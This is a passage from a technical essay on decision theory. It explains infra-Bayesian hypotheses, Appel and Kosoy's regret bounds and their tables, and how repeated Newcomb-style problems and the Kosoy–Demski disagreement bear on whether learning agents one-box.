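All these agents need the true world, or something very close to it, among their hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, weakens this requirement by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. In the version of Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis M assigns to each action a a closed convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. In every round, the environment may pick any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on the whole past. The value of an action is its expected reward in the worst case:

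f(a) = the minimum of the expected reward over all distributions in M(a)

An agent that knows M is true takes the action with the highest f(a). One of Appel and Kosoy's examples is a household robot that can predict how objects move but can give only a range of possibilities for what people will do.

Repeated Newcomb's problem fits this form if we describe the predictor only by its results. Consider the hypothesis that the opaque box is full with probability at least 0.99 whenever the agent one-boxes, with no restriction on what happens when it two-boxes:

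| Action | Probability that the box is full | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | 0.99 to 1 | 990,000 to 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| two-box | 0 to 1 | 1,000 to 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The agent one-boxes because the hypothesis links its action directly to the content of the box, even though the box is already filled when the agent acts. The agent doesn't need a program for the predictor or an explanation of how the predictor knows what it will do.

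An "action" can also be a policy for a whole episode, so the result may depend on what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. In counterfactual mugging, a hypothesis about whole policies can assign an average of $45 to paying and $0 to refusing. A *robust Markov decision process* can't express this dependence, because the environment chooses each reward and next state from a set that depends only on the current step, state and action. It can specify only that the agent gets either $0 or $100 after tails. The worst case is $0, so paying is worth −$5 on average and the agent refuses.

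### What the regret bounds guarantee

For a true hypothesis M, Appel and Kosoy define the regret after T rounds as

T · (the highest f(a) of any action) − (the agent's expected total reward)

in the worst environment that M allows. If this grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward in the Newcomb example must come to at least 990,000 in the long run. Unlike the regret discussed in connection with BRIAs, this kind does not favour two-boxing. The benchmark is the value of one-boxing under the hypothesis, so two-boxing forever for $1,000 per round would have enormous regret. If several hypotheses are true, the guarantee holds for each of them, including the one that promises most.

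The size of the regret depends on the class of hypotheses. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gave a bound for classes in which linear equations define the sets M(a). Appel and Kosoy improve it, along with an earlier bound by other researchers for robust Markov decision processes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| Hypotheses | Earlier bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
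| linear | Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W · T) | Z · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W · T) |
| robust Markov decision processes | H² · (S · A · T²)^(1/3) | H · √(S³ · A · T) |

In the linear case, Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations. The parameter s measures the angle at which the equations meet the boundary of the set of all distributions, and R measures how sensitive the problem is to small changes. The numbers of actions and observations must be finite, but the bound does not depend on them. With ten dimensions, the new bound is ten times smaller.

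In the second case, there are S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps. The new bound requires that every hypothesis allow some behaviour of the environment under which the expected reward for the rest of an episode never exceeds 1. This condition accounts for one factor of H in the improvement over the earlier bound, which did not need it. The new bound still grows more slowly with the number of episodes, as √T instead of T^(2/3). Neither of the new algorithms is computationally efficient.

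The method combines a predictor with a rule for choosing actions. For a finite list of hypotheses, the predictor is a small betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy take partly from Garrabrant inductors. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions lie outside the hypothesis's sets. A separate, pessimistic bettor profits if the market predicts more reward than the agent gets. The market sets its prices so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so none of them can keep winning. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared distances between the predictions and the sets of a true hypothesis add up to at most about 12.2, with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. This bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, while the bound for Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent grows in proportion to the number itself.

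Besides predicting well, the agent must try actions that distinguish between hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy measure how hard this is with a *decision-estimation coefficient*, roughly the regret an agent must risk on hypotheses it can barely tell apart from its current predictions. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the difference between those hypotheses and the predictions, and prediction errors accumulate slowly enough, regret grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

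Since each round or episode starts afresh, these bounds don't cover traps that last beyond an episode. The hypotheses also include only the agent's actions or policies, not its computation. Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) departs further from the standard setting, but the regret bounds don't cover that theory.

### Whether repetition settles these problems

Kosoy and Abram Demski have disagreed about how much repeated play can resolve. Kosoy wants a theory with provable learning guarantees, which requires problems that an agent can learn from experience. Demski objects that repetition does not determine the outcome in ASP, where the predictor has less computing power than the agent. A learning agent might still end up two-boxing, or might never settle on an action.

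The regret bounds do not rule out Demski's objection. The hypothesis in the Newcomb example requires the box to be full with probability at least 0.99 in *every* round where the agent one-boxes. But Appel and Kosoy's algorithm chooses its actions at random, so a predictor that knows only the probabilities can't tell in which rounds the agent will one-box. An agent that one-boxes 1% of the time will then usually find the box empty when it does, so the hypothesis is false and its guarantee no longer applies.

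A hypothesis that remains true in Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) would have to allow for any prediction. The worst case is then 0 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing. An agent that always two-boxes has no regret by this worst-case standard, although always one-boxing would earn nearly a million per round. An agent may also fail to settle. In asymptotic decision theory (ADT), an agent whose list contains both embedders for ASP keeps switching between one-boxing and two-boxing.

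Longer episodes can lead an agent to one-box. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 rounds and the predictor's probability for one-boxing is again the share of one-boxing among the agent's last 100 choices. Even if the agent starts with the worst possible record, a plan to one-box throughout earns $49.5 million in the first 100 rounds and $900 million in the rest, or $949,500 per round. A plan to two-box throughout guarantees only $1,000 per round. An agent that compares these two plans by their worst cases will therefore one-box.

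This answers Demski's objection for predictors that learn from the agent's record within an episode. It answers the objection for predictors that reason from the agent's code only if they can foresee which plan the agent will choose. The designer must also choose episodes long enough for the predictor to respond, and the regret bounds don't determine that length.
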